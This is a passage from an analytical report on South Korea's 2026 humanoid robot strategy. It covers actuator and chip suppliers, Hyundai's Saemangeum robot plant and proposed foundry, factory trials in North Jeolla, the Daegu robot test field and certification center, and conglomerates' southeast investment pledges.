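| Company | Robot parts | Customers and plans |
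|---|---|---|
| LG Electronics | Axium actuators | Its own CLOiD home robot, and outside customers from 2027 |
| Hyundai Mobis | Actuators | Boston Dynamics' Atlas; planned to start full mass production in 2026 |
| HL Mando | Actuators | Chose them as a future growth business in 2025 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek | Actuators, camera modules, sensors and glass substrates | Confirmed in 2026 that they would enter the market |
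| Aidin Robotics | Hands with its own force-torque sensors | Expects data factories to increase demand |
| RS Automation | Motion controllers, motor drives and position sensors | Is building a platform to test Korean parts together |

Most of the plans of the large companies come from The Asia Business Daily's *The Race for 'Humanoid Popularization' Begins* (2026).

Hyundai Mobis has the clearest route to making actuators in high volume, because Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, belongs to the same group. Mobis wants to learn to control quality and cost by making actuators for Atlas, then sell a wider range of parts to other customers, 이데일리 reports. At 30 actuators per robot, excluding the hands, the planned 30,000 Atlas robots a year would need 900,000. The 1,080 Korean humanoids that the government will buy by 2030 would need about 32,000, roughly as many as two weeks of Atlas production.

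Relying on a single large customer is also a risk. If Atlas sells slowly, Mobis will have an expensive, underused production line. Other robot makers may hesitate to buy actuators from Mobis because its sister company competes with them. LG could face the same problem, since it plans to unveil a two-legged robot in the first quarter of 2027 while selling actuators to other companies.

LG is trying to make the market less fragmented. It has agreed with HD Hyundai Robotics, Doosan Robotics, Yujin Robot and others to develop parts that follow a national standard issued in September 2026, according to 류. The standard gives companies a common way to describe an actuator's functions, characteristics and product details, and the government intends to extend common specifications to motors and controllers. Robot makers could then compare products more easily, and suppliers could offer one product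 to several customers.

This is useful but limited. Two actuators with the same type of description may still have different bolt holes, widths and torque limits, so replacing one with the other could mean redesigning the arm. The standard is for service robots, so makers of factory humanoids would have to choose to follow it.

Parts that work well separately can work badly together, for instance when a controller is tuned for a stiffer gear. *알에스오토메이션, '에이전틱 로보틱스'로 K-로봇 부품 생태계 조성 나서* (설, 2026) describes RS Automation's work on a platform where makers of motors, gears, actuators and hands could connect their products and measure how each combination performs. The platform's AI would start with data on friction, stiffness and gear errors and correct for them during operation. Good software can compensate for some of a gear's imprecision, which might help Korean gears compete with better Japanese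 ones, but it can't stop a weak gear from wearing out.

Aidin Robotics is much smaller than the car and electronics groups, but it makes two of the three weak parts, hands and sensors. Designing them together lets a company build the sensor into the fingers from the start and avoid paying another supplier's margin. It would still need large orders to bring the price down.

### Can car suppliers catch up with China?

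Korea's car suppliers are fairly well placed to make complete actuators. An electric power steering unit contains a motor, a reduction gear, a torque sensor and a controller, almost the same parts as a robot joint. Companies that make these units know how to produce them by the hundred thousand, trace a fault to a batch and lower the cost every year. Electronics companies have similar experience with cameras and small motors.

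But a robot joint is harder to make in some ways, because it has to be light enough for the rest of the arm to carry and it reverses direction constantly under changing loads. Car suppliers are also used to large, predictable orders for one design, and without Atlas they would get small orders for many designs from the Korean humanoid market.

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to a news item on I-Connect007. Some contain foreign parts, but Chinese suppliers can still sell to a home market hundreds of times larger than the 1,000 robots a year in the Korean plan. China's car groups are also moving into robots, so Korea isn't the only country with car suppliers that could switch to making robot parts.

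Chinese suppliers may benefit from the Korean plan. In a July 2026 study, the Shanghai Library advised Chinese companies that supplying core parts to Korea is more practical in the short term than selling humanoids there. It also warned them about strong local competitors, Korean safety and data rules, and their own lack of after-sales service. Korean suppliers have an advantage in service. Several manufacturers told The Asia Business Daily that parts from abroad can take months to arrive and are sometimes unavailable. A factory with a stopped robot might pay more for a replacement part that arrives the next morning.

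Korean robot makers disagree about how much to buy from Korean suppliers. At the October forum, Hyundai Motor and Rainbow Robotics warned that Chinese companies could take over the Korean market and urged the government to lead the building of a Korean supply chain, the Electronic Times reports. A Doosan Robotics official was more cautious, telling The Asia Business Daily that core parts take a lot of investment and that the company weighs quality, technical needs and strategy when choosing between Korean and imported parts. Lee Isu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology responded to this kind of argument by saying that a company relying only on foreign parts becomes more dependent over time and keeps too little of the profit.

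Each position is reasonable for different parts. Korea has a good chance of succeeding in complete actuators, where Mobis and LG have guaranteed first customers and relevant experience. It is much less likely to catch up soon in precision gears, and it can't become independent in magnets without another source of rare earths. A rule requiring Korean parts throughout the robot would force robot makers to pay more for the parts where Korean suppliers are weakest.

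### Processors for robots

Running an AI model on board with a 100-watt processor would use a tenth of a robot's 1-kilowatt-hour battery every hour. The processor also needs fast memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the one RLWRLD started from, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To run it once every 44 milliseconds, the processor has to read all 16 gigabytes about 23 times a second, or more than 360 gigabytes a second. Storing the parameters less precisely would reduce the amount of data to read, but might make the model less accurate.

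The chip project includes these processors, known as on-device AI chips. Samil PwC's list of the project's chips also includes next-generation memory, server chips and defense chips, but it gives no designer, manufacturer or delivery date for a robot chip. The industry ministry had already made the ability to design and produce such chips a priority of its 2026 research spending, according to MLex's *South Korea to focus industrial R&D spending on AI chips, humanoid robots* (2026).

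Samsung, which makes both memory and processors for other companies, is the obvious Korean manufacturer for robot processors. Korean memory makers could also contribute, because robots need fast memory that uses little power.

The ministry's processor program is due to produce prototypes in 2028, the same year the industrial humanoids should go on sale. Those prototypes will still need testing, corrections and a production run, so the first humanoids will probably use foreign processors, just as LG's CLOiD uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor. Robot makers that switched to a Korean chip later would have to adapt and retest their software, so the chip would have to be clearly cheaper or use much less power to justify switching.

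## Saemangeum and Hyundai's robot production

In February 2026, four months before the June briefing, Hyundai Motor Group agreed to invest about 9 trillion won at Saemangeum. Only 400 billion won of that is for making robots. Construction of the robot plant should start in 2028, and its planned output is about 30,000 robots a year. These will probably be wearable, industrial and logistics robots, since Hyundai seems to plan to build its humanoid, Atlas, at its American plant. The government also wants a foundry at Saemangeum that would build robots for small companies, but the foundry had no known customers by early December 2026.

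### Hyundai's February pledge

Hyundai signed a memorandum of understanding with the government and North Jeolla province on 27 February, with President Lee at the ceremony. The group's site, in the city of Gunsan, covers 1.1 square kilometers. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) set out five investments that add up to 8.9 trillion won, and 임 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도*, gave more exact starting dates in October:

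| Investment | Amount (won) | Share | Construction starts | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 5.8 trillion | 65% | March 2027 | 2029 |
| Solar power | 1.3 trillion | 15% | Late 2027 | 2029, with more capacity by 2035 |
| Hydrogen plant | 1 trillion | 11% | Late 2027 | First operation in 2029 |
| Robot plant and parts cluster | 400 billion | 4.5% | 2028 | 2029 |
| "AI hydrogen city" | 400 billion | 4.5% | Not given | Not given |

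Some of the data center money will also support robot development. Hyundai plans to train robots for difficult movements in digital twins, which are virtual copies of real workplaces, according to *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026). But the same computers will also train self-driving software around the clock and simulate crashes, airflow and battery cooling. Hyundai hasn't divided the 5.8 trillion won among these uses.

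All of the 8.9 trillion won predates the June plan. It wasn't entirely new in February either, because it is part of a 125.2 trillion won program for 2026 to 2030 that Hyundai announced in 2025. 양 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'···'피지컬 AI' 거점 기대* that by 10 June the government was already lifting restrictions on Saemangeum and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to cooperate in Hyundai's project.

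The June plan added a government promise to develop a robot foundry and a parts cluster, although Hyundai's February announcement had already included a foundry plant and a zone for parts suppliers. 류 reports that the government sees Hyundai's investment as a way to encourage other companies to invest.

A memorandum of understanding usually doesn't oblige anyone to build. But on 30 October, Hyundai Motor, Kia, Hyundai Mobis and other companies in the group made a final decision to invest in the data center, though they were still working out financing with the Korea Development Bank. 송 mentions no such decision on the robot plant.

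### Atlas and its first factory job

Atlas comes from Boston Dynamics, an American company that also makes the four-legged robot Spot and the warehouse robot Stretch. 남 reports that Hyundai controls the company and was moving in June to buy the remaining shares.

Boston Dynamics presented the production version of Atlas at the CES trade show in January 2026. The robot has 56 degrees of freedom and a reach of up to 2.3 meters, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). It can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 kilograms continuously, and it works at temperatures from −20 to 40 °C. The battery lasts about four hours, after which Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps it.

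These are the maker's own figures, and they describe the body. Like the reports of Korean trials, they leave out error rates and breakdowns.

Atlas is training at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, in a center that imitates a production line. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that the center began pilot operations in June 2026 and was in full operation by September. Operators control the robots remotely to record training data, much as RLWRLD's operators do with ALLEX. Boston Dynamics plans to move the center in 2027 to a building about ten times as large.

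Atlas is due to start its first real job in 2028 at the same Georgia plant. It will sequence parts, which means arranging them in the order that cars on the line will need them. Hyundai wants it to assemble parts by 2030. Sequencing is a good place to start because the robot can work beside the line, and a person can catch a misplaced part before it reaches a car. Assembly is much harder because the robot must push parts together with the right force.

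Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia plants around the world over the next few years. Neither Lee nor IT之家 gives a date for using them at the Korean plants, where the union wants a say in the decision. The group also plans a US factory that could build 30,000 robots a year. If the factory made only Atlas, it could build all 25,000 in ten months, so it would soon need outside customers.

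The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries may become a customer for Atlas. It will test the robot from early 2027 as the first company outside the car industry to join the program, according to EconoTimes' *Boston Dynamics Plans Spot Deployments at GlobalFoundries Facilities* (2026). Hyundai's own plants can accept an unfinished robot to serve the group's strategy. GlobalFoundries has no such reason, so an order from it would be better evidence that Atlas is useful.

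### Which robots Korea will build

Hyundai's target for Saemangeum is also about 30,000 robots a year, but the two factories are separate plans and will probably make different products. The Saemangeum factory will make "robots including wearable ones", according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor Group to invest $6.3 bln in AI data centre*. Internet Info Agency (2026) also lists industrial and logistics robots, and neither source mentions Atlas.

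In November, North Jeolla's governor, Lee Won-taek, and local members of the National Assembly visited Hyundai's robotics laboratory in Uiwang, south of Seoul. The news site iNews24 reports that Hyundai showed them MobED, a small platform on wheels, and X-ble Shoulder, a wearable device that supports a worker's raised arms. Such products would fit the descriptions of the Saemangeum factory.

Simpler robots would also fit the plant's budget. Spending 400 billion won on capacity for 30,000 robots a year comes to about 13 million won (roughly $10,000) per robot of annual capacity. That seems low for a factory that makes humanoids and their joints, but more plausible for one that assembles simpler robots from bought parts. Hyundai could still add Atlas later, which the government would surely welcome.

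If Atlas production stays in the United States, Korea's humanoid targets become harder to reach. Goldman Sachs's forecast that Korea will account for 30 percent of humanoid production in ten years would depend on companies much smaller than Hyundai. The 30,000 robots from Saemangeum would hardly help, because products such as wearable shoulder supports aren't humanoids. Korea would still benefit from making parts for Atlas, such as Hyundai Mobis's actuators. Kim Jung-kwan's 20 percent target might be easier to meet if he counts American-made robots from a Korean-owned company.

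### How a robot foundry would work

The word "foundry" comes from the chip industry, where some companies manufacture chips that others design. A robot foundry would manufacture robots for start-ups that have a working prototype but no factory. The start-up would hand over its drawings, parts list and software. The foundry's engineers would change whatever is too slow or expensive to build, buy the parts, make the tools and assemble a trial batch. They would then calibrate each joint and run the finished robot for some hours before shipping it.

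Sharing a factory can be much cheaper for small companies because each sells so few robots. Suppose a production line costs 10 billion won and lasts five years, or 2 billion won a year. If one of Kim's 30 robot companies sold 33 robots a year, its own line would cost about 61 million won per robot. If all 30 shared the line and built 1,000 robots a year between them, the cost would fall to 2 million won per robot.

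The real saving would be smaller, because a chip foundry can use many of the same machines and steps for different customers, while two robots may share hardly any parts. A robot foundry would have to change tools and retrain its staff for each design. It could still use the same warehouse, purchasing department, test equipment and quality inspectors for all of them. Using the same actuators in different designs would also increase the saving.

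If Hyundai runs the foundry, start-ups would also have to trust it with their designs, even though it makes its own robots and may want the production line for itself in a busy year. They would face less risk with a separate operator, or with a contract that guarantees them capacity and keeps their drawings away from Hyundai's robot designers.

It is still unclear who will own the foundry. Hyundai said in February that its cluster would offer foundry services, and *現代汽車集團斥資9兆 新萬金建機器人AI氫能中心* (吳, 2026) reported in October that these would help small and medium-sized companies. But the industry ministry, MOTIR, said at a meeting chaired by Lee on 10 August that the government would build a foundry at Saemangeum to make parts for start-ups. 김 of the news agency 아시아뉴스통신 describes the project as confirmed but gives no budget or operator. The two announcements could describe one partly publicly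 funded plant, or a Hyundai robot plant and a smaller public workshop for parts. A start-up that can assemble its robots but can't get gears at a reasonable price might prefer the workshop.

The published accounts of the project report no foundry customers, contracts or prices. Hyundai is the most likely buyer of its own robots, since it has car plants to equip. The government aims to put about 1,000 robots a year in workplaces, which would use only a thirtieth of the planned capacity even if all of them came from Saemangeum. Most of the output would have to go to Hyundai's plants, private Korean buyers or export markets.

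Humanoids for the ten industries should go on sale in 2028, but Hyundai's robot plant won't be finished until 2029. The first start-ups with a product to sell will need another manufacturer for at least a year, and would then need a good reason to switch to Hyundai.

### How Hyundai is supposed to attract other companies

The government hopes that suppliers will follow Hyundai to Saemangeum to sell to it, and that their presence will then attract robot makers. Choi Seo-ho, a Hyundai executive, told a National Assembly forum in September that many car parts makers were moving toward robot parts. Hyundai was talking to the government about lower rents and other help to reduce these companies' initial costs, Jin of ZDNet Korea reports.

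Choi also proposed making Saemangeum a special zone where companies could demonstrate robots and self-driving vehicles without the usual restrictions. He said the data center would focus on physical AI instead of language models and that other companies could use it. Access would be valuable to a small robot maker, but the company would still need training data. Choi said teaching a robot to fold laundry or assemble objects takes tens to hundreds of times as much data as teaching it to run around.

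North Jeolla plans to add its own incentives, including a shared factory where Hyundai's suppliers could rent space and a center to help companies grow. With MOTIR, it is also seeking a 240 billion won center where companies could develop, test and certify robots and parts, iNews24 reported in August. Testing close to the factory could save a small company time, but Daegu already has a certification center under construction. Dividing the work between the two centers would be better than buying the same equipment for both.

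Orders matter more to a supplier than rent, though. A parts maker that moves to Saemangeum has to buy machines and find workers before Hyundai buys any parts. Cheap land reduces the supplier's loss if the orders don't come, but a multi-year purchase contract would protect it more.

Hyundai also gives suppliers a reason to stay in the southeast. In July it pledged to invest 42 trillion won there over ten years, nearly five times its Saemangeum investment. According to AutoTechInsight's *Hyundai Motor Group plans $27.5B investment in South Korea's Yeongnam region*, the program includes parts clusters. A supplier with a plant near Ulsan might reasonably ship robot parts across the country instead of opening a second plant.

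Lee Won-taek, then governor-elect, planned to court other large companies over the summer, including LG Electronics, Naver and Rainbow Robotics, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Wontae Vows to Make North Jeolla Korea's Special Capital*. Later reports on the project mention no commitment by any of them to make robots at Saemangeum. In late October, Hyundai's vice chairman, Chang Jae-hoon, still said other companies' investment would follow if the government and the Assembly gave their support, according to 최 (2026) in *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도*.

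### The test lab at Jeonbuk National University

On 9 February, before Hyundai's pledge, North Jeolla announced a plan for a robot cluster built around a test site for physical AI. The cluster's main markets would be farming, construction, food and logistics. The province makes more than 95 percent of Korea's commercial vehicles, according to smartcity.go.kr, a government site. It also has many makers of farm machinery and special-purpose vehicles, which tend to build many models in small numbers. Their factories are harder to automate with fixed machines, so they are a good test for more adaptable robots.

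The most concrete results come from Jeonbuk National University in Jeonju, which led a trial from August to December 2025 with 21.9 billion won of national funding, according to the university's *Jeonbuk Launches Full-Scale AX Industry Based on Physical AI* (2026). Its partners included KAIST and Hyundai Motor. About 5.2 billion won went to a lab with two parts. One reproduces a small production line, from the supply of materials to inspection, and the other has humanoids, two-armed robots and motion-capture equipment for recording training data.

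The partners also tried the technology at three local car parts makers. 이 (2026), in *공장장은 AI, 로봇은 동료…전북 피지컬AI 심장부 가보니*, reported the results:

| Company | Work | What the trial added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.H. Autoread | Machining steering wheels | Mobile robots between steps, automated assembly | Output up 7.4% |
| Daeseung Precision | Cutting hydraulic control blocks | Mobile robots for materials, automated machining | Output up 11.4%, defect rate 19.4% better |
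| Donghae Metal | Welding car body parts | Mobile robots for materials, robot arms for loading | Output up 5.1%, lead time down 10% |

These are useful gains for factories that already ran well, but they are much smaller than the productivity gains of over 20 percent that the science ministry, MSIT, credits to its 2025 projects in North Jeolla and South Gyeongsang. The ministry may have used a different measure, or the South Gyeongsang factories may have done much better. The published output figures for the three North Jeolla companies don't support the claim.

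Most of the improvement probably came from ordinary automation. Wheeled robots carried materials and arms loaded machines, jobs that factories elsewhere have automated without robot foundation models. The trial didn't need humanoids for these results. A manufacturer would also need to know what the equipment cost and how long the higher output would take to pay for it. The source doesn't report either figure.

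The lab's more ambitious work is at an earlier stage. When 이 visited in August, a researcher told an AI agent called Neo to start the whole process, and ten machines switched to standby. Another researcher asked a robot arm to move a green hammer to position two, and it did. For now, the arms handle objects with clear shapes, such as hammers and screwdrivers. Researchers also control a Chinese Unitree robot remotely to record precise movements and combine the recordings with data from Nvidia's simulator.

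The follow-on project, which started in 2026, is meant to connect machines from different makers under one operating system, with an AI agent as factory manager. It belongs to MSIT's program for regional AI adoption. North Jeolla's part is worth 736.7 billion won, about half of the total, and includes a research center and a test factory in Wanju, next to Jeonju. The national government will pay up to 515 billion won of North Jeolla's part. About 200 companies, institutes and other bodies took part in this year's call for proposals, according to 이.

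The lab's staff say that some older machines have no interface through which outside software could control them, and that changing a process that already works is expensive. The researchers therefore want to test separate functions, such as supplying, moving and assembling parts, and combine them when a company designs a new factory. Lee Jun-woo, who manages the program for a national IT agency, said that it can't yet sell a whole factory as a package.

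This would suit Saemangeum well because everything there will be new. Hyundai could design its robot plant around the lab's software from the beginning, and as a partner in the 2025 trial, it already knows the people building that software. The local suppliers the government wants to help mostly have old factories, so they would benefit more slowly.

### Land, power and people

Reclamation work at Saemangeum began in 1991 and is still unfinished. The Electronic Times reports that people call it "sleeping land". In August 2026 the agency in charge of the area proposed to finish the reclamation in 2035 instead of 2050 and to triple the industrial land, from 12.1 to 37.5 square kilometers. Given this history, the project may well miss the new date too. But Hyundai's 1.1 square kilometers are only 3 percent of the enlarged industrial area, so its plant doesn't depend on the whole schedule. A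 delay would do more harm to the companies that are supposed to come later.

Transport links are less ready than Hyundai suggested in February, when it gave rail, port and airport connections as a reason for choosing Saemangeum. In August, Gunsan's mayor, Kim Jae-jun, was still asking officials in Sejong to support a new airport and a railway to the port. He also asked for long-term land leases, which suppliers would need. Hyundai can move robots by truck, but a parts maker that depends on exports might wait for the railway.

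Electricity is mainly a problem for the data center, which will need 100 megawatts, according to 김 (2026), in *전북도, 현대차 투자 연계 '피지컬AI·청정수소·AI데이터센터' 3대 축 육성*. In September Hyundai set up a company to build 200 megawatts of solar power. Solar panels in Korea average about 15 percent of their rated capacity, so these would supply around 30 megawatts. Hyundai wants a gigawatt by 2035, which would average about 150 megawatts but produce nothing at night. The data center will need the grid or a lot of storage, and so will the hydrogen plant if it runs around the clock.

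Skilled workers may be harder to find than land. Hyundai opened an office in Gunsan on 30 October, and 임 reports that its staff will deal with living conditions as well as permits, which suggests the group expects some trouble persuading engineers to move there. The province is planning a campus for physical AI that could train local people, but a student who starts a two-year course in 2027 would only just have finished when the plant opens. Hyundai's forecast of 71,000 jobs is a poor guide to how many workers the plant itself will need, because it covers all 8.9 trillion won and includes jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy.

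Many local companies are also too small to change direction easily. The province's 215 farm machinery companies employ 2,020 people, an average of nine each. iNews24 reports concern that North Jeolla's manufacturers could fall behind because they have little capacity for digital work. A company of nine people can't spare an engineer for a year to redesign a gearbox for robots, however low the rent is. The shared factory and test center would help most if their staff also did some of the engineering.

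Officials and Hyundai have responded with a joint task force on permits and infrastructure. By early December, Hyundai had begun the approval process for the data center and expected to finish it by the end of the year. It also planned to set up two companies in November, one to build the center and one to run its processors. The center may open slightly later than planned. In February Hyundai promised to complete it by 2029, but 송 reports that service will begin in early 2030. The building itself could still be ready in 2029.

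The robot plant is on the same schedule as in February, but it has made the least visible progress. When the governor visited Hyundai's laboratory on 23 November, the two sides were still discussing how to build a supply chain for robot parts. Earlier that month, the province had asked the National Assembly for money in the 2027 budget for five projects worth 1.3 trillion won, iNews24 reports. Only some of them involve building robots. The five include a factory for farm robots at Saemangeum and support for robot start-ups, but also a center for memory chips.

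It is unclear how much of this the Assembly funded when it passed the budget on 2 December. In his account of MOTIR's budget, 박 lists no separate item for the foundry, though some of the 41 billion won for the Korean robot industry could go to it. The ministry also has 140 billion won for regional "growth engine" projects, and North Jeolla is trying to get robots chosen as one of its engines. In August Lee Jae Myung told ministries that the next year would decide whether the mega-projects succeeded. The clearest signs of progress on the foundry in that time would be a budget, an operator and a first customer.

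## Robot testing and company investment in the southeast

The plan has two robot bases, Saemangeum and Daegyeong, which is the city of Daegu and the surrounding province of North Gyeongsang. Companies are supposed to build and test robots in Daegyeong, close to the car plants, shipyards and electronics factories that might buy them. The project for the main test site, in Daegu, dates from 2024, and the site was due to open in 2028. On 3 July 2026 six business groups pledged 312 trillion won for the southeast. Only Samsung's pledge of 19 trillion won for the city of Gumi explicitly includes building robots, and that money also covers a data center.

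### Why Daegu and North Gyeongsang

Daegyeong has many suppliers and customers nearby, unlike Saemangeum, which has land and a large investor but few of either. 류 reports that the government wants to connect Daegyeong with the neighboring car, shipbuilding and electronics industries for trials of industrial robots. President Lee said in a speech that Yeongnam, the southeast as a whole, builds 80 percent of Korea's ships and 44 percent of its cars (Financial News, *President Lee on "Southern Coast Aerospace Industry Belt"*, 2026).

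But much of that industry is outside Daegyeong. Lee named electronics in Gumi and steel in Pohang, which are both in North Gyeongsang, but he also named cars, ships and petrochemicals in Ulsan, which is outside the region, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). Samsung's shipyard is farther south, on the island of Geoje. All of these places are close enough to Daegu that a company could fix a robot there and return it to a customer's plant the same week.

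The government's regional programs follow the same division. In August it chose AI robots as one of four "growth engines" for Daegyeong (Kim, *Gumi City Puts All-Out Effort Into Emerging as a New Industrial Hub*, 2026). The four for Busan, Ulsan and South Gyeongsang are shipbuilding, future mobility, aerospace and defense, and nuclear power (Busan Metropolitan City, *Busan, Ulsan and Gyeongsangnam-do Select Four Growth Engines for the Southeast Region*, 2026). Robot makers and shipyards therefore fall under different programs, which someone will have to coordinate.

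Cities within Daegyeong also competed for a national "specialized complex" for robots, a status that usually brings faster permits and help with infrastructure. Gumi promoted its strength in robot components, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gumi City Launches Full-Scale Effort to Attract Robotics Industry Specialized Complex* (2026). Its joint bid with Pohang listed 933 companies and 1.4 trillion won of investment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Participates in AI EXPO KOREA 2026* (2026).

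By the end of September, Daegu had won the status for humanoids, Edaily reports. Twelve leading local companies plan to invest about 2.2 trillion won over the medium and long term, and the city wants to use this to bring its machinery and car parts makers into the robot business. It is unclear whether Gumi or Pohang also won a designation. This would matter to Samsung, which plans to build humanoids in Gumi and has asked for such a complex.

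Cho Young-hoon, who heads KIRIA, the agency that runs the factory trials, is less confident than the city. In August he called for a sober assessment of Daegu's robot industry and for more public money to help very small companies adopt robots, according to Edaily. Under the 2027 program for small manufacturers, a factory that wants the full 1 billion won for a trial has to contribute about 430 million won itself. Many small parts makers will not have that much to spend on a trial.

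### The test field

The June plan includes a test field for industrial robots in Daegyeong, tied to the car, shipbuilding and electronics industries, according to Samil PwC. No separate budget, test standards or opening date for it have emerged. It is probably the National Robot Test Field in Daegu, or an extension of it.

The previous government announced the National Robot Test Field in March 2024, with a budget of 199.8 billion won (about $150 million) and a site of roughly 165,000 square meters in Dalseong county, on the edge of Daegu. Asia Business Daily's *Daegu to Become K-Robot Mecca... Establishing 'National Robot Test Field'* (2024) describes a site for real and virtual testing, with services starting in 2028. The project followed from a December 2023 robot strategy, and the industry ministry set up a task force with 37 experts to carry it out, according to Asia Business Daily's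 *200 Billion Invested, Full-Scale Construction of Daegu National Robot Test Field Begins*. If this is the test field in the June plan, the plan mainly adds a closer connection to factories.

Virtual testing is useful because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a robot completes *n* attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, provided the attempts are independent and resemble the real job. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the tester needs about 3,000 failure-free attempts, which take 50 hours at one a minute. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 would take 5,000 hours. A data center can run thousands of simulated attempts at once, but simulators model friction and contact poorly, so a robot that handles plugs or cables still needs long tests with real ones.

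The site will also house the humanoid certification center due in 2030. It will cost 18.6 billion won and test three things, according to 서울신문's *국내 첫 ‘휴머노이드 로봇 안전인증센터’…2030년 대구에 들어선다* (2026):

- Dynamic stability, or whether the robot keeps its balance while it moves. A tester might push it, give it an uneven load or put it on a wet floor.
- The reliability of its AI, including what it does in a situation it has not seen before.
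- Cybersecurity, or how easily an outsider could take control of the robot or read its camera images.

The center is also supposed to help companies meet European Union rules. If European authorities accept its results, a Korean maker could avoid testing the same robot twice. The industry ministry chose the project in April 2026, and the partners held their first meeting on 24 July, 아시아뉴스통신 reports.

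Companies can already have parts tested. In July the Daegu Mechatronics and Materials Institute, which runs the certification project, invited makers of humanoids and their components to apply for free or subsidized technical support until 30 September. It offered to measure the precision and repeatability of robot modules and to expose parts to heat, humidity and sudden temperature changes.

Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to the same point. Under ISO 9283, the usual international standard for industrial arms, the robot moves to a point 30 times. The tester finds the center of the positions it reached and calculates:

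repeatability = average distance from the center + 3 × standard deviation of those distances

If the average distance is 0.03 millimeters and the standard deviation is 0.01, the repeatability is 0.06 millimeters. A robot with excellent repeatability can still miss its target by the same amount every time, so buyers need a separate figure for accuracy. Neither number indicates whether a humanoid will fall over, so the center also needs new kinds of tests.

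Edaily reports that KIRIA also wants to use the test field to train robot AI on data from real workplaces. Its headline compares the site to the hall where Korean students take their university entrance exam. If companies train their robots on recordings from the same courses used for testing, the robots can learn those courses and score well without getting better at factory work. KIRIA could prevent this by keeping some courses secret and changing them often.

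### The fence rule and the sandbox

Theresia reports that the June plan promises "unprecedented regulatory sandboxes" for physical AI. To get one of these temporary exemptions, a company explains which rule blocks the trial, where it wants to use the robot and how it will protect people. If the authorities agree, the company can run the trial under set conditions, and regulators can use the results to decide whether to change the rule.

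The fence requirement for industrial robots is the rule that most directly keeps robots away from people. Collaborative robots don't need a fence, but their makers must obtain a product safety certificate. In mid-2024 no organization in Korea could issue it, so makers had to get expensive certification abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Suseo Station Area to Open "Gangnam RobotPlus Test Field"*.

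Humanoids are harder to fit into this system because they still have no dedicated safety standard. The October approval covered only 20 humanoids. The general fence rule still applied, so a company with a similar robot would need its own exemption. Individual exemptions are manageable for 20 robots but not for the 1,000 a year that the government wants in workplaces. To reach that number, Korea needs a standard and an agency that can certify robots against it, so the center in Daegu may help robot makers more than further exemptions would.

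Daegu already has a regulation-free zone for mobile collaborative robots (Kim, 2025, *Daegu City Accelerates Creation of Innovative Robot Industry Ecosystem*). These are robot arms on moving bases, so they can approach people anywhere on the floor, whereas a fixed arm has a known reach. The government has also promised "Mega Special Zones" for Busan, Ulsan and South Gyeongsang, with easier regulation as one of seven kinds of support. It is not yet clear which robot rules these zones would relax. Companies were already using regulatory sandboxes before June, so the government has yet to show what is "unprecedented" about its promise.

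### The pledges in Jinju

On 3 July, four days after the June briefing, Lee attended another briefing at a university in Jinju, in South Gyeongsang. Headlines tend to credit the 312 trillion won announced there to Samsung, Hanwha and Hyundai, but those three pledged only about half of it. The rest came from SK, LG and Doosan, according to *삼성·한화·현대차, 영남권 피지컬 AI·우주항공·AI 데이터센터에 312조 원 투자* (2026), which gives these amounts:

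| Group | Amount (won) | Main purposes | Named robot project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK | 140 trillion | 2-gigawatt AI data center | None |
| Samsung | 60 trillion | Humanoids, data center, batteries, electronic parts, ships | Humanoid production in Gumi |
| Hanwha | 55 trillion | Satellites, launch vehicles, data centers for space and defense | None |
| Hyundai Motor | 42 trillion | Self-driving vehicles, parts clusters, AI in manufacturing, aerospace | None, though parts and manufacturing AI could include robots |
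| LG | 9.4 trillion | Chip substrates | None |
| Doosan | 5.1 trillion | Small nuclear reactors | None |

The amounts total 311.5 trillion won, 45 percent of which is for SK's data center. Doosan and LG have robot businesses, but their pledges are not for robotics.

*Samsung’s Noh Tae-moon* (Kong, 2026) reports that Samsung will invest 60 trillion won in four cities. Samsung Electronics and the IT company Samsung SDS will invest 19 trillion won in an AI data center and humanoid production lines in Gumi. Samsung SDI will invest 16 trillion in batteries in Ulsan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics 15 trillion in chip substrates and capacitors in Busan, and Samsung Heavy Industries 10 trillion in advanced ships and marine infrastructure in Geoje.

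This is almost certainly the 60 trillion won that the Electronic Times column linked to Samsung's new robot business. *삼성, 영남에 60조원 투자* (서, 2026) reports that Samsung presented the whole sum as a plan for a "global physical AI innovation cluster". But part of the money is for AI server capacitors rather than robots, and the Gumi investment is less than a third of the total.

Samsung hasn't published how it will split the 19 trillion won for Gumi between computing and robot production, but robots will probably get much less than the total. Hyundai's 100-megawatt data center at Saemangeum will cost 5.8 trillion won, while its robot plant will cost 400 billion. At a similar cost, a few hundred megawatts of computing in Gumi could use up most of Samsung's money there. Even if the whole 19 trillion went to humanoids, robots would account for 6 percent of the Jinju pledges.

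It is more reasonable to count the batteries as robot investment than the substrates. Samsung SDI plans to start mass-producing all-solid-state batteries for humanoids and electric cars in 2027. These batteries have a solid between the electrodes instead of the usual liquid, so they can store more energy for the same weight and are less likely to burn. Both advantages suit robots that carry their own batteries and work near people. Counting all 16 trillion won for Ulsan would raise the robot share to 11 percent, but some of that money is for grid-storage batteries, and cars will probably use far more cells than robots will.

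In return, Samsung Electronics chief executive Noh Tae-moon asked for a specialized robot complex and incentives that would give the company conditions comparable to those of its competitors. Lee promised support with taxes, finance, regulation and infrastructure. Kong's report gives a start date for the batteries but none for the humanoids, so the Gumi production lines may depend on the terms the two sides agree on.

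### Overlap with the June plan

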